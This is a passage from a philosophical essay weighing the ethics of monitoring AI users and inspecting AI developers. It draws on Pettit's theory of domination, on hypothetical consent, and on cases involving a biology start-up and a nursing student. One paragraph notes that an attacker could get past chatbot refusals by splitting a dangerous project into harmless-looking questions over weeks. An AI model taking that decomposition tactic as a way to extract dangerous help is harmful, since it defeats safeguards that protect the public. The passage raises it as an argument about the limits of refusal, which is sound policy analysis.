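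Königs doubts that collecting data is wrong in itself. He imagines a state that collects everything but has perfect safeguards, so that no official or future government can misuse the data. He thinks it would be irrational to object to this, though he admits the idea makes him uneasy. But the example doesn't refute Pettit, because a state with unbreakable safeguards can't interfere at will. No real state has such safeguards, so both philosophers have reason to worry about actual surveillance.

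In *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination*, the philosopher Tom Sorell claims that the National Security Agency's bulk collection dominated only a tiny fraction of Americans, because so few were at risk of arrest. He thinks the program's main fault was secrecy, which kept even elected legislators from supervising it properly. He is probably right about the secrecy. But Pettit's definition of domination depends on whom the agency could interfere with, however unlikely it was to do so, and that group may have been much larger.

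On Pettit's account, a state's power does not dominate its citizens, even without each one's consent, if they share control of it equally enough to pass what he calls the "tough-luck test". Those who lose from a decision must have good reason to see it as bad luck rather than the result of officials' ill will. A novelist whose violent chapter is sent to a reviewer could reasonably see that as bad luck if a public law applied the same criteria to everyone and a court could correct mistakes, but not if officials had secretly lowered the threshold for review for members of one religion.

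Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects that a people powerful enough to control the state would also be powerful enough to dominate any individual. Pettit replies that citizens control the state through fixed procedures such as elections and lawsuits, and do not form a single body that can turn on anyone it likes. This may not reassure an unpopular minority, since voters can elect a party that promises to monitor that minority.

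Skinner accepts that security may require some surveillance, provided that people know in advance what it covers and why, and that the bodies responsible answer to Parliament. Republican theorists such as Skinner in effect replace individual consent with public control. Public control could justify monitoring someone who refuses consent, but not running a secret programme. It also gives no say to a chatbot's foreign users, because they have no vote.

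### What reasonable people would accept

Supporters of monitoring can also appeal to hypothetical consent. Airline passengers put up with being searched partly because everyone else on the plane is searched too, and reasonable people might accept some monitoring of AI for the same mutual protection. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, given the complaints that others would have without it. Someone who dies from an engineered pathogen has a much stronger complaint than someone whose chat a computer has scanned.

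However, monitoring would save the lives of very few of the people monitored. In the invented example, saving 200,000 lives among 8 billion people would lower each person's risk of death over the decade by one in 40,000, roughly the risk of driving 2,000 miles in the United States. Many people would probably accept an automatic check of their chats in return, but far fewer would let a stranger read about their marriage, and hardly anyone would wear a freedom tag.

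What is reasonable may also vary from person to person. Someone from a community that the police have treated unfairly has a stronger reason to reject monitoring than someone who has never had trouble with the police. As Simmons argued, being offered a good bargain is not the same as consenting to it. Hypothetical consent is therefore most useful for working out fair terms, such as a narrow list of dangers to monitor for.

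### Risks that AI developers impose

The public never agreed to the risks that AI developers take. If an advanced model could cause a catastrophe, its developer is exposing billions of people to that danger, including many who will never use the model. Like the owner of a nuclear plant, the developer then has little ground to object to inspections without its consent.

Bostrom's own categories support this argument. Universal surveillance is mainly a response to weapons that any individual could use. Some of the other disasters he describes come from powerful organisations, which may take a risk because their rivals are taking it, or may wrongly expect a technology to do more good than harm. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would do much to reduce dangerous rivalry between states, and thinks it could make it worse. If the danger comes from a race between AI laboratories or a mistake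 inside one, reading the public's chats will not reveal it.

Developers can reply that everyone imposes risks on others without asking. If drivers needed the consent of every pedestrian, nobody could drive. But most people benefit from driving, the risk from any one driver is small, and drivers need licences. An AI developer may impose a far larger risk and keep much of the profit. The developer can fairly say that its models may lead to new medicines for people who never agreed to the risk. But surgeons need consent even from patients who would benefit from surgery, so benefiting people does not by itself remove the need for their consent.

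An AI developer has a weaker claim than its users to refuse monitoring, at least when the monitoring concerns its models and security. Its staff still have private lives, so reading their personal messages would need a separate justification. The law should also limit inspectors' access to users' conversations, or inspecting a company would become another way of watching the public.

### A start-up and a student

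Suppose a three-person start-up rents 500 chips for 30 days to train a model that designs proteins. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the training takes about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a twentieth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. President Biden's revoked 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the start-up would have exceeded it.

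The danger is plausible, but usage records can't show whether the model could help to design a toxin. The government could reasonably require the cloud company to verify the start-up's identity and the founders to declare what the model is for, whether or not they consent. If the model is for biology, a specialist could test it before release. Reading the start-up's code is harder to justify, because the start-up imposes much less risk than a leading laboratory and a leak of its secrets could ruin it. Before reading the code, inspectors should have to show that the test found something dangerous or that the founders refused to allow the test.

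Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how anthrax spreads, and then whether someone could make it spread more easily. She may be curious or preparing for an exam. The chatbot can explain the disease and refuse to give details that would help someone make a weapon, without keeping a record or telling anyone. This removes most of the danger from a single conversation.

Refusing to answer dangerous questions would not stop an attacker who split a project into harmless-looking questions and asked them over several weeks. Finding that person would require comparing stored conversations, which is the main thing monitoring can do that refusal can't. This could justify keeping conversations about dangerous pathogens for a limited time and having a specialist read them if a worrying pattern appeared. It would not justify demanding a student's passport, storing her conversations about other subjects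 or calling the police because she asked two questions about pathogens.

The argument about developers does not apply to the student, because she has not put anyone at risk. If she refuses monitoring, the right to monitor her has to come from a public law with outside supervision. On Pettit's view, the chatbot company would dominate her even if its own rules were as narrow as such a law, because it would be free to change them.
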